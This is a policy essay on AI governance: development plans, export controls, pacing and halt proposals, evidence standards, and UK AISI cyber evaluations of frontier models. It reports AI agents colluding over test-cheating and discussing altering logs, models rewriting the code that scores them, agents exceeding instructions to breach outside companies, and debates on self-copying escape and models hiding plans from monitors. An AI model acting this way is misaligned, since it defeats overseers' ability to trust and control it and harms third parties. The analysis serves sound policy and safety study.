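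How much alignment matters for cyber defence depends on the AI's job. Many of the best defences, such as offline backups or a second login check, use no AI. When a government uses a model to look for flaws, as Britain does, an engineer can confirm and fix each flaw it reports, and the fix stays in place whatever the model's aims were. A misaligned model could still withhold some flaws or insert a new one into a repair, leaving the government less protected than it thought. The risk is much greater when an AI guards a network by itself, with permission to make changes and nobody checking them in time.

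Barak doesn't think the present path leads to the outcome he hopes for. According to Mowshowitz, Barak's plan would need a cap on the rate of AI progress, and he knows of no good way to set one.

### Measures that can help or harm

The earlier calculation about faster repair assumed that repair doesn't make matters worse. That assumption is safe for hospital software but not for every measure. Nick Marsh explains why in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project. He sorts the possible courses of AI development into four plans:

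| Plan | Who sets the pace | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China, by agreement | Both slow down, and each checks that the other isn't secretly training more powerful models |
| B | The US government, without a strong agreement | It builds a lead of at least a year, sabotages projects that won't cooperate, and spends the lead on automated alignment research |
| C | Companies with some concern about alignment | They gather computing power and try to get ahead, so that they can afford to slow down later |
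| D | Companies in an open race | The leader isn't concerned about alignment, though a handful of its employees work on the risks |

Marsh thinks Plan A is by far the best and Plan B the next best, but that Plan C or D is the most likely. Distinguishing between the plans is useful because the same measure can help under one and do harm under another.

Whether US export controls on advanced AI chips help or do harm depends on the plan. Under Plan B, they probably help if AGI is close, because they leave China with less computing power to race with. Under Plan A, they may do harm, because they encourage smuggling, and smuggled chips are hard for inspectors to count. They also push China to build its own chip industry, which would make an agreement harder to verify.

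The effect on bargaining is just as unclear. If both countries expect the United States to win the race, China has more reason to want a deal, but the United States has less reason to offer one. Marsh reports that opinions within the AI Futures Project vary. He is more enthusiastic about allowing exports of chips with built-in verification hardware.

Suppose the controls do good worth g if the world follows Plan B and harm worth h if it follows Plan A, and let q be the probability of Plan B. Leaving the other two plans aside, the controls are worthwhile only if q is greater than h/(g + h). If g and h are equal, the threshold is one half, so an official who can't tell whether q is 40% or 60% doesn't know whether to tighten the controls or repeal them. With hospital repairs, a similar uncertainty about p affected only the size of the benefit.

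Much of this uncertainty concerns China, and no theory of alignment would remove it. Alignment still matters because it affects how much time researchers need. If they need one more year and the United States has a two-year lead, the country can slow down alone, and controls that lengthen the lead are useful. If they need ten years, no plausible lead is long enough, so only an agreement can provide enough time, and anything that makes an agreement harder to verify is harmful. Lifland thinks that many years are necessary and that the American lead is far shorter. Amodei thinks a year or two would help a great deal and wants to keep the controls, though he also has a separate aim, which is to stop authoritarian states from building powerful AI first.

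Some cybersecurity measures have the same problem. Securing a data centre against a foreign state's spies keeps them from stealing a model, but Marsh points out that it may also hide dangerous progress from outsiders and encourage racing, since developers have less reason to race if they expect thieves to copy their work. Repairing a hospital's remote-access software, by contrast, affects neither the American lead nor anyone's ability to count chips. The argument therefore applies to measures that affect the race between developers, which most defences against criminals don't.

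Marsh does not conclude that the government should wait. He proposes steps that he expects to help, or at least do little harm, under all four plans. They include a joint committee of Congress with the power to question the companies under subpoena, and a registry of where AI chips are and who owns them. He also proposes funding equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones, so that a future agreement wouldn't require shutting the data centre down.

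People who agree about the danger also disagree about tactics because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Alexander supports Plan A but opposes urging companies to stop unilaterally and their safety-minded employees to quit. According to Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander fears this would ruin Plan C's chances, since that plan depends on having such people inside the companies. He thinks the tactic makes sense only under certain assumptions, including that alignment is "highly doomed" anyway. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could pause on its own, have its staff work on alignment and products, and resume training if nobody followed. Such a pause does much less damage if it fails, so a company could try it without first deciding how hard alignment is.

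### How long to slow down

The policies this camp supports range from preparing to slow down to stopping altogether. The least demanding comes from an open letter from July 2026, signed by 1,224 employees of leading AI companies. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives the text, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they needed to assume only that development might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results.

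Amodei goes further and wants companies to slow down now, though not to halt training. His two reasons are the Hugging Face intrusion and recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable AI models. In September he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian ones.

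He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying alignment with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, and he believes that with "an extra year or two" researchers could greatly reduce the risk. That belief assumes that what they learn from today's models will still apply to much stronger ones.

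Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and writes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. The essay also proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen that period. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

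Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks the proposed ones are too short. The AI Futures Project's model predicts that a 60-to-90-day period, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain estimates. If they are roughly right, the initial waiting period would fall far short of the year or two that Amodei wants, so his plan depends on lengthening it or on his other steps.

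Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate Plan A. If China insisted on racing, he would fall back on Plan B and develop AI as slowly as possible without losing. In *AI 2040*, the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), wants to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

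Under the agreement, both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities until, in the mid-2030s, they have systems about as able as the best human experts. They then hold it there and use those systems to research alignment. The plan can start before anyone has solved alignment, but it assumes that people can control systems of that ability, that the systems will do honest research or people will notice when they don't, and that the problem can be solved in the time available.

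That time is limited. Alexander expects the agreement to collapse if it lasts too long, as arms control treaties have. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, three years after the two sides fell out over Ukraine. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips might also be able to build a dangerous AI in secret in a little over a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, people will eventually be able to train such an AI on equipment too small for inspectors to find. The project's plan therefore gives alignment researchers a decade or two, and would fail if they needed a century.

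Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want to halt the development of superintelligence. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. They say that training doesn't let developers choose which goals a system ends up with, and that a failure with a superintelligence would leave nobody alive to try again. On this view, a year or two of careful work on current models doesn't help enough.

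MIRI's governance researchers published a draft international agreement in November 2025 to implement a halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power anyone may use for training, track AI chips to verify this, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI. The halt would last until development could proceed without catastrophic risk, which in the draft includes misuse and conflict between states, so a government could sign the agreement without accepting everything in the book. Lifland calls it Plan S and would accept it as an alternative to Plan A.

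Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). On its face, a permanent ban would stay in force even if somebody solved alignment.

### Whether a halt needs a theory of its own

Critics have a good objection to the book's argument, which is that a halt rests on a contested theory too. Yudkowsky and Soares make a confident prediction about systems that nobody has built, and no tested account of alignment confirms it. Someone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view of legitimacy will say that a state may not impose a worldwide limit on that basis.

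But people can also argue that ignorance is a reason to halt. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, without knowing where the edge is. He wrote in September that Amodei wants to slow to about 50, when the only safe thing is to stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström revised the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14 days.

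This argument does not require a theory of where the danger begins, but it does require knowing that danger is near, which sceptics dispute. It also assumes that stopping is safe. A halt in AI development could break down after some years, and whoever restarted first would then have better chips and algorithms. To choose a halt over a slowdown, a government has to judge how likely that is, as well as how dangerous it would be to continue.

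The objection also applies to the alternatives. Amodei's belief that careful companies can make the risks very small is itself a claim about how hard alignment is, and no settled theory supports it. A government can start a chip registry without deciding who is right, but to choose among a 60-day delay, a ten-year delay and an indefinite halt, it has to rely on someone's estimate of how long alignment will take.

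## The case for waiting for stronger evidence

A government that trusts none of these estimates can put off costly rules until it has better evidence. The people who recommend this usually want more evidence that a danger is real and that AI makes it worse, rather than a settled theory of alignment. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks in September 2024. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, wants regulators to understand the marginal risk first, meaning the danger that AI adds to what existing computer systems make possible. If criminals can already buy a good intrusion tool, for example, a rule that stops chatbots from writing one will inconvenience honest programmers without protecting hospitals from attack.

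*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), a critique of this position, quotes both men. It also quotes 17 researchers who wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments pursue "highly committal" policy. That standard would affect a cap on training but would hardly affect repairs to hospital software.

### What an early rule can cost

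An early rule may regulate the wrong models. Some proposals apply only to models whose training exceeds a certain cost or amount of computing power, and even Casper and colleagues accept that both can be poor proxies for danger.

A rule can also discourage useful work before it takes effect. In a study that the economist Joshua Gans cites in his work on AI, Galasso and Luo found that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability law became possible. That drop doesn't measure how many good implants patients went without or how many dangerous ones they avoided.

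A mistaken rule may be hard to repeal. Companies that have paid to comply with it may want to keep it because it puts new competitors at a disadvantage. But repeal isn't always difficult. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that President Biden had issued in October 2023. Repealing an act of Congress would have required new legislation.

### Learning by using AI

Waiting makes sense only if the government learns something in the meantime, and economists disagree about how it would learn. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) modelled a society that learns about a technology's risks over time, and concluded that it should adopt the technology gradually. Gans points out that the society in their model learns about these risks no matter how little it uses the technology, as if researchers could find the harms in a laboratory.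 In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he assumes instead that harms come to light only through real use. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his paper, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples.

Suppose that full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and that there is a 40% chance that it also does damage of 3 in each period. Society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period, because 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2. By the end of that period it knows whether AI does the damage, and it can stop if so. It therefore has a 60% chance of gaining 1 in the second period, which is worth 0.6. The trial is worth 0.4 overall, even though society initially expected AI to do more harm than good.

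More generally, let b be the benefit, d the damage, μ the probability that AI is harmful, and δ the weight society gives to the second period. Full use is worthwhile when μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). (Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which doesn't follow from his equations.) With the numbers above and equal weight on both periods, the limit is 50%; it would be 33% if society learned nothing from the trial.

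This reasoning assumes that society can stop using AI after adopting it. If it can't, the same trial loses 0.2 in both periods. The size of the damage matters even more. If the damage is 1,000 instead of 3, the limit falls from 50% to 0.2%. Gans's argument therefore suits harms that society can survive while it learns, such as cheating in schools, much better than it suits catastrophes. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommended small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people could find harms while they could still limit the damage.

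### The evidence that changed Gans's mind

At the end of August 2026, Gans said that the evidence he had been waiting for had arrived. He wrote in *It's worse* (2026) that anyone who argues for waiting has a responsibility to act once the evidence appears, and that with the Hugging Face intrusion, this had happened sooner than he imagined. He had read the outside investigators' analysis, which found that agents that were not supposed to communicate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages about how to cheat in a test and had discussed altering the logs that might expose them.

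He added that "we don't have good options for dealing with it". In his 2024 model, a planner who discovers that AI is harmful simply stops using it, but in 2026 nobody had an easy way to stop. Waiting is worth less if the evidence arrives before the means to act on it, so some people favour a third course of building the capacity to act while the evidence comes in.

The intrusion also does not fit his account of learning well. The evidence came from a company's own tests, not from customers using a product, so slower adoption would not have delayed it. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption seems closer to the truth for this danger, although the test was not contained and damaged an outside company.

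In Gans's model, any sign of harm is conclusive, but real incidents are more ambiguous. Kapoor and Narayanan interpreted the same intrusion mainly as a failure of precautions that companies can correct. A government that decides to wait should therefore say in advance what evidence would end the wait. Otherwise its advisers will disagree about each new incident much as they disagreed about the forecasts.

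### Extraordinary claims

Most warnings about AI concern things that have not happened yet. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* applies the maxim in its title to Amodei's warning of an internet-wide botnet. The article objects that almost any cost seems tolerable once a calculation includes human extinction, even though the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability.

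One argument for waiting is that AI risks should be assessed with the discipline of the scientists who built the atomic bomb. In 1942 they worried that an atomic explosion might set off a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the atmosphere would dissipate it, and found that it could not. The first test went ahead three years later.

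This example supports caution at least as well as it supports waiting. The scientists did their calculation before the explosion, without asking the people who were worried to prove that the sky would catch fire. They could also work out the answer from physics without running the experiment. A settled theory of alignment might allow a similar calculation for a new AI model. Without one, developers have to learn partly from trials, and the warnings are about what might happen in a trial.

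It also isn't obvious which claims are extraordinary. Criminals already run botnets, and agents have already broken into other companies' systems, so the surprising parts of Amodei's warning are the scale and the timetable. How much evidence a government needs also depends on what it plans to do. A family will buy a smoke alarm without any sign of a fire but would want much stronger evidence before moving out. The maxim is a good reason to be wary of halting AI development, which would be very costly, but not to put off measures that cost little.

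### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice governments face when AI advances faster than researchers can study its risks. Early measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait for stronger evidence, harm may arrive before they are ready, when it may be too late to prevent or reverse it.

An invented example shows how to weigh the two mistakes. Officials think there is a 20% chance that a pathway is dangerous. A measure that blocks it costs 4 this year and 6 next year. If they wait, they will learn by next year whether the pathway is dangerous, and will pay for the measure only if it is. But if it is dangerous, it has a probability q of causing a loss of L before they find out.

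| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act now with a rule that nobody can repeal | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| Act now, and repeal the rule next year if the pathway is safe | 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2 |
| Wait | 0.2 × (qL + 6) = 0.2qL + 1.2 |

Let L be the size of the loss and q the chance that a dangerous pathway causes it during the wait. The expected loss from waiting is 0.2qL + 1.2. If nobody can repeal the rule, acting now is better than waiting when this is more than 10, so qL must exceed 44. If officials can repeal it, the threshold falls to 5.2, so qL must exceed 20. For a loss of 100, officials should accept a permanent rule only if q is above 44%, but a repealable rule if q is above 20%.

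Officials also need less evidence that the pathway is dangerous if they can repeal the rule. If qL is 30, a permanent rule is worthwhile only when the probability of danger is above about 28%, or 10/(30 + 6). For a repealable rule, the threshold is about 13%, or 4/30. Someone who worries that early rules are hard to undo has a good reason to demand strong evidence for permanent rules, but a much weaker reason to oppose a rule that officials can easily drop.

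The example assumes that the officials will learn the truth next year whatever they do. If their rule prevents the use that would have revealed it, as Gans would expect for some harms, they won't know whether to repeal the rule, and the power to repeal it is worth much less. They may also wait without learning the truth, in which case they risk the loss this year and face the same choice next year.

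### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues think that governments will often wait in vain, because companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons to withhold it. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company patched the problems but never published a report on the decisions that had led to them. Lawyers commonly warn companies against writing down dangers, since the documents can lose them a lawsuit.

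A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the 1986 disaster, and that success helped lead the engineers to neglect safety warnings.

Some people who call for more evidence may not want any. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer argued against climate action because the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues print these statements beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing California's AI bill, and ask readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped run its campaign of denial. He later broke with the company and came to see the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".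 They also note that five of the 17 researchers who asked for a high evidentiary standard had not listed their ties to for-profit companies, some of which future AI rules might affect.

These precedents show that an industry can ask for evidence in bad faith, but not that AI is dangerous. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco companies were disputing evidence that existed. By contrast, much of the evidence about a severe loss of control over AI is missing.

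Casper and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they don't ask governments to restrict AI at once. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because those rules produce the evidence. They propose 15 goals, which fall roughly into six groups:

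| What society would gain | Goals |
|---|---|
| Expertise in government | A national institute that studies risks and evaluates systems |
| A record of what exists | Registration of the most capable systems; basic facts about each system and its intended uses; reports on the computing power used |
| Assessments of danger | The developer's own risk assessment; an independent one; a plan to reduce risks to society |
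| Descriptions of safeguards | Documents on security measures; documents on how to shut a system down |
| News of what happens in use | Monitoring reports after release; incident reports; labels on AI-generated content |
| Ways to check the developers | Access to the documents, with redactions for the public; comparison of developers' documents in court; protection for whistleblowers |

By their count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted 14 of the 15 at least in part. Britain and the United States had each put only one into effect, a national institute.

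A company might complain that the paperwork is a burden, or that it will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do the most demanding parts, and that stricter rules will follow only if policymakers conclude from the information that they are necessary. The second reply is stronger, because people who want policy based on evidence can't easily object to evidence on the grounds that it might change policy.

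More seriously, the documents may be as inconclusive as the outside tests of Astra were. Process rules make officials more likely to learn the truth while they wait, but an assessor can't report what the available tests don't measure.

The two camps also agree more than they appear to. The 17 researchers asked for a registry, monitoring and incident reports too, although they didn't specify how regulators should bring these about. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether the law should require companies to provide them.

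### The precautionary principle

Some lawyers argue that states have no right to wait. The precautionary principle, which governments often invoke in environmental law, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay may have serious and irreversible consequences. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. They claim only that the risk can't be dismissed, not that it is high, and they acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the principle requires.

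A government that accepts this duty still has to decide what to regulate. Suppose it considers banning models that find software flaws. The ban would keep those models from attackers, but also from the teams that Britain uses to find weaknesses in its own systems. Banning the models might lead to serious harm, and so might allowing them. Nobody is certain about either, so a precautionary government could defend either choice. A duty to prevent extinction likewise leaves open whether to delay AI development or ban it.

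The principle therefore helps justify acting, but the other three uses of a theory require knowledge of the danger. A government that took precautions against every imaginable risk would run out of money.

### How good the evidence is

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) accept the precautionary principle but add that governments deciding which risks deserve attention must consider how severe and how plausible each risk is, and what safeguards are available. Their review, published in October, tries to establish how plausible active loss of control is.

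They began with published accounts of how people might lose control of an AI, and picked out eight properties that such an AI might have. They then gathered 19 studies that tested for these properties. Three of the reviewers independently rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the results would hold outside the experiment. A majority vote settled each rating. If a study failed on any of these counts, they called its evidence speculative. If it mostly deserved caution, they called the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on which way the result pointed. They reserved "highly plausible" and "highly implausible" for studies that were sound on most counts, and then combined the judgements for each property:

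| Property | What the AI would do | Studies | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Make plans and pursue goals by itself | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Create and maintain copies of itself | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursue an unintended goal that worked well in training | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Change people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
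| Reward hacking | Exploit flaws in how its training scores it | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resist being shut down | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Use knowledge of itself and its circumstances | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Create false beliefs to get some result | 7 | Weakly plausible |

(Some studies tested more than one property.)

Uuk and colleagues grade the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", meaning that experiments with serious limitations have shown signs of danger. The grade is not an estimate of probability.

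One of the reward hacking studies shows why the grade isn't higher. Researchers trained language models on tasks that became easier and easier to cheat at. Some of the models then rewrote the code that scored them, which nobody had trained them to do, and further training didn't fully remove the behaviour. But this happened in fewer than one in a hundred attempts, and only after artificial training. The study is good evidence that a model can learn to do this, but much weaker evidence of how often an ordinary model would.

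The grades depend partly on the raters' judgement. Stricter scoring would lower most of the properties to speculative, though strategic deception would remain weakly plausible. More generous scoring would raise agency and strategic deception to highly plausible. The reviewers also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favours striking results, so a lack of alarming studies in the sample is unlikely to explain the weak grade. Three of the six authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, so they had no obvious motive to make the evidence look weak.

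The bigger limitation is that the reviewers stopped looking for new studies in August 2025, so the review leaves out the incidents of 2026 and all the models involved in them. The only property they judged implausible was situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell a test from real use, and Astra could often do that. A government that used the review to assess that property would be relying on evidence about models that developers have since replaced.

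Better studies won't necessarily supply the missing evidence. To show convincingly that an AI can copy itself across the internet and evade capture, researchers would have to let one try. Uuk and colleagues think responsible researchers may never be able to produce highly realistic evidence of the most dangerous properties. A government that insists on such evidence before acting might therefore get it only from the disaster itself. Uuk and colleagues also advise regulators not to apply one standard of proof to every kind of risk, because the evidence for dangers with complicated causes will look weaker than the evidence for equally serious dangers with simple causes.

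The review also warns regulators not to divert resources from risks with stronger evidence behind them. It recommends steady investment in more realistic tests, independent evaluators, monitoring after release and incident reporting. Several of those measures are on Casper's list, and a government can adopt them at modest cost without restricting what anyone may build. The review gives a government no grounds for a cap on training and doesn't propose one.

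## Whether cyber defences depend on why an attack happens

Researchers can safely test a model's hacking by letting it attack a simulated company. The evidence on hacking is therefore better than the evidence on loss of control, and it covers much newer models. Cyberattacks are also a good test of whether policy needs a theory of alignment, because attackers with very different motives can use the same weakness. A criminal can use a model to exploit a flaw in a hospital's remote-access software, and an agent that exceeds its instructions while doing something else can exploit the same flaw. In 2026, agents exceeded their instructions in this way and exploited weaknesses at outside companies.

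OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra, calls for safeguards against malicious users and against the model's own unauthorised actions. A harder case is a model that hides its aims and behaves well whenever it thinks people are watching. Uuk and colleagues found only weak evidence for strategic deception, but a defence that assumes the model is honest would fail in this case.

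### What models can do in a simulated attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By May, a later version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts.

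The network was an easy target. Its designers had built in a route for the attacker to find, nobody was defending it, and a model was not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. For each model, it calculates the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to *How fast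 is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. The length would grow almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and another new model, GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends.

The exact rate is uncertain. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests can no longer measure the limit of its ability. AISI also limits how much text a model may process in each attempt, to keep results comparable over time, so the results understate what recent models can do. But leaving out any single model moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

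In December AISI reported on a much harder simulation, Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls and "no deliberately planted route to compromise", according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI spent five months building it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models received no login details and one objective, to gain administrative control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run as $168 and the median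 time as 15.4 hours.

The test conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, a mistake in setting up the network gave them more access than AISI intended, and no security team was watching. Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

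OpenAI had already classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help. (Hardened systems are ones that their owners have made especially difficult to attack.)
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

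Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI made a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In other tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

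Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, also reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but it reports no success against "fully hardened targets". The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". Irregular also found that Astra was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, scoring 52% to Sol's 51%. A company that watches its network closely may therefore be safer than the Zero Energy result suggests, since nobody was watching that network.

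None of these tests required a theory of alignment. They measure what a model can do when someone tells it to attack, so they don't show whether it would ever attack without being told.

### Six defences and three kinds of attacker

In the table below, "works" means that a measure lowers the risk, not that it removes it.

| Measure | Criminal using a model | Agent overstepping its task | Model that hides its aims |
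|---|---|---|---|
| Faster patching | Works | Works | Works, unless that model makes the repairs |
| Stronger identity checks | Works | Works if the agent has no login of its own | Works if the model has no login of its own |
| Limits on who may use cyber functions | Works until criminals can get a similar model elsewhere | Helps little | Helps little |
| Security of model weights | Keeps thieves from running the model without safeguards | Helps if the agent tries to copy itself | Helps, if it holds against an attacker already inside |
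| Trained refusals | Stops many harmful requests | Helps only if the model also learns to stay within its task | Uncertain, because the model may behave well only in tests |
| Monitoring of a model's reasoning | Can expose misuse on the developer's own servers | Works if the model writes down what it is doing | Weak, because the model may leave its plans out |

Patching depends least on why an attack happens, because it closes the flaw to every attacker. Haigh's main advice is to reduce the opportunities open to "any capable attacker (human or AI-assisted)".

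Identity checks are slightly different because companies often give an agent a login on purpose. A passkey, which replaces a password with a secret stored on the user's device, makes it harder for a criminal to steal an employee's account, but it doesn't stop an agent from misusing its own. The company can limit the damage from both by restricting what each account may do. Banks similarly cap what a cashier can pay out without first working out which cashiers are dishonest.

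A limit on who may use a model's cyber functions does depend on why an attack happens, because it only keeps out customers who mean harm. It also doesn't cover a developer's own tests, and OpenAI says unauthorised action is a danger during development as well as after release.

Anyone who steals a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run it without the developer's monitoring. OpenAI protects Astra with encrypted copies and stricter isolation, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The same protections would make it harder for a model to copy itself out of the developer's systems.

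People disagree about how likely a frontier model is to escape by copying itself. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, thinks people couldn't unplug such a model because it would copy itself to thousands of computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, sees "a zero chance" of Anthropic's most capable models escaping this way, because they need what are functionally supercomputers, which exist almost entirely in data centres. His argument is strong for a copy on somebody's laptop, but weaker for a copy in another company's data centre. A developer doesn't have to decide who is right, since the risk of theft by humans is reason enough to protect the weights.

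### Who finds and repairs flaws faster

Attackers and software owners can use the same model to find flaws. AISI's engineers spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test version of their research platform. AISI reports that they found and fixed several problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Owners have some advantages. They can give a model their source code, and one repair to widely used software can protect everyone who installs it, but an attacker needs only one flaw that somebody hasn't repaired.

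Speed matters most once a flaw becomes public. If an attacker then needs 30 days to build a working attack and a hospital needs 50 days to install the repair, the hospital is exposed for 20 days. If the hospital cuts its repair time to eight days, as the British government did for known weaknesses, the exposure disappears. But if AI cuts the attacker's time to one day, the hospital is still exposed for seven days. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench suggests that attackers with such a model could work much faster, and Haigh now tells organisations to fix flaws within hours. When only the attacker knows about a flaw, there is no repair to install, so the hospital has to limit what an intruder can reach, notice the intrusion and restore its systems.

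Many organisations can't repair their systems in hours, or at all. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* quotes NCSC chief executive Richard Horne, who blames "years of technical debt", meaning upgrades put off to save time or money. The summary of NCSC's *Cyber chief* also cites "tech on the cheap" as a cause. Energy companies run old systems that weren't designed to connect to the internet, and some older industrial equipment is hard to patch or can't support modern security controls. Haigh wants organisations to take such systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them. He acknowledged that none of his advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

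AI makes software flaws easier for both attackers and defenders to find, but defenders also have to repair them. AI may therefore help defenders when software is well maintained and attackers when it isn't. A company with a modern system and a team of engineers can act on a list of a thousand flaws, while a small water company with 20-year-old equipment may be able to fix very few of them.

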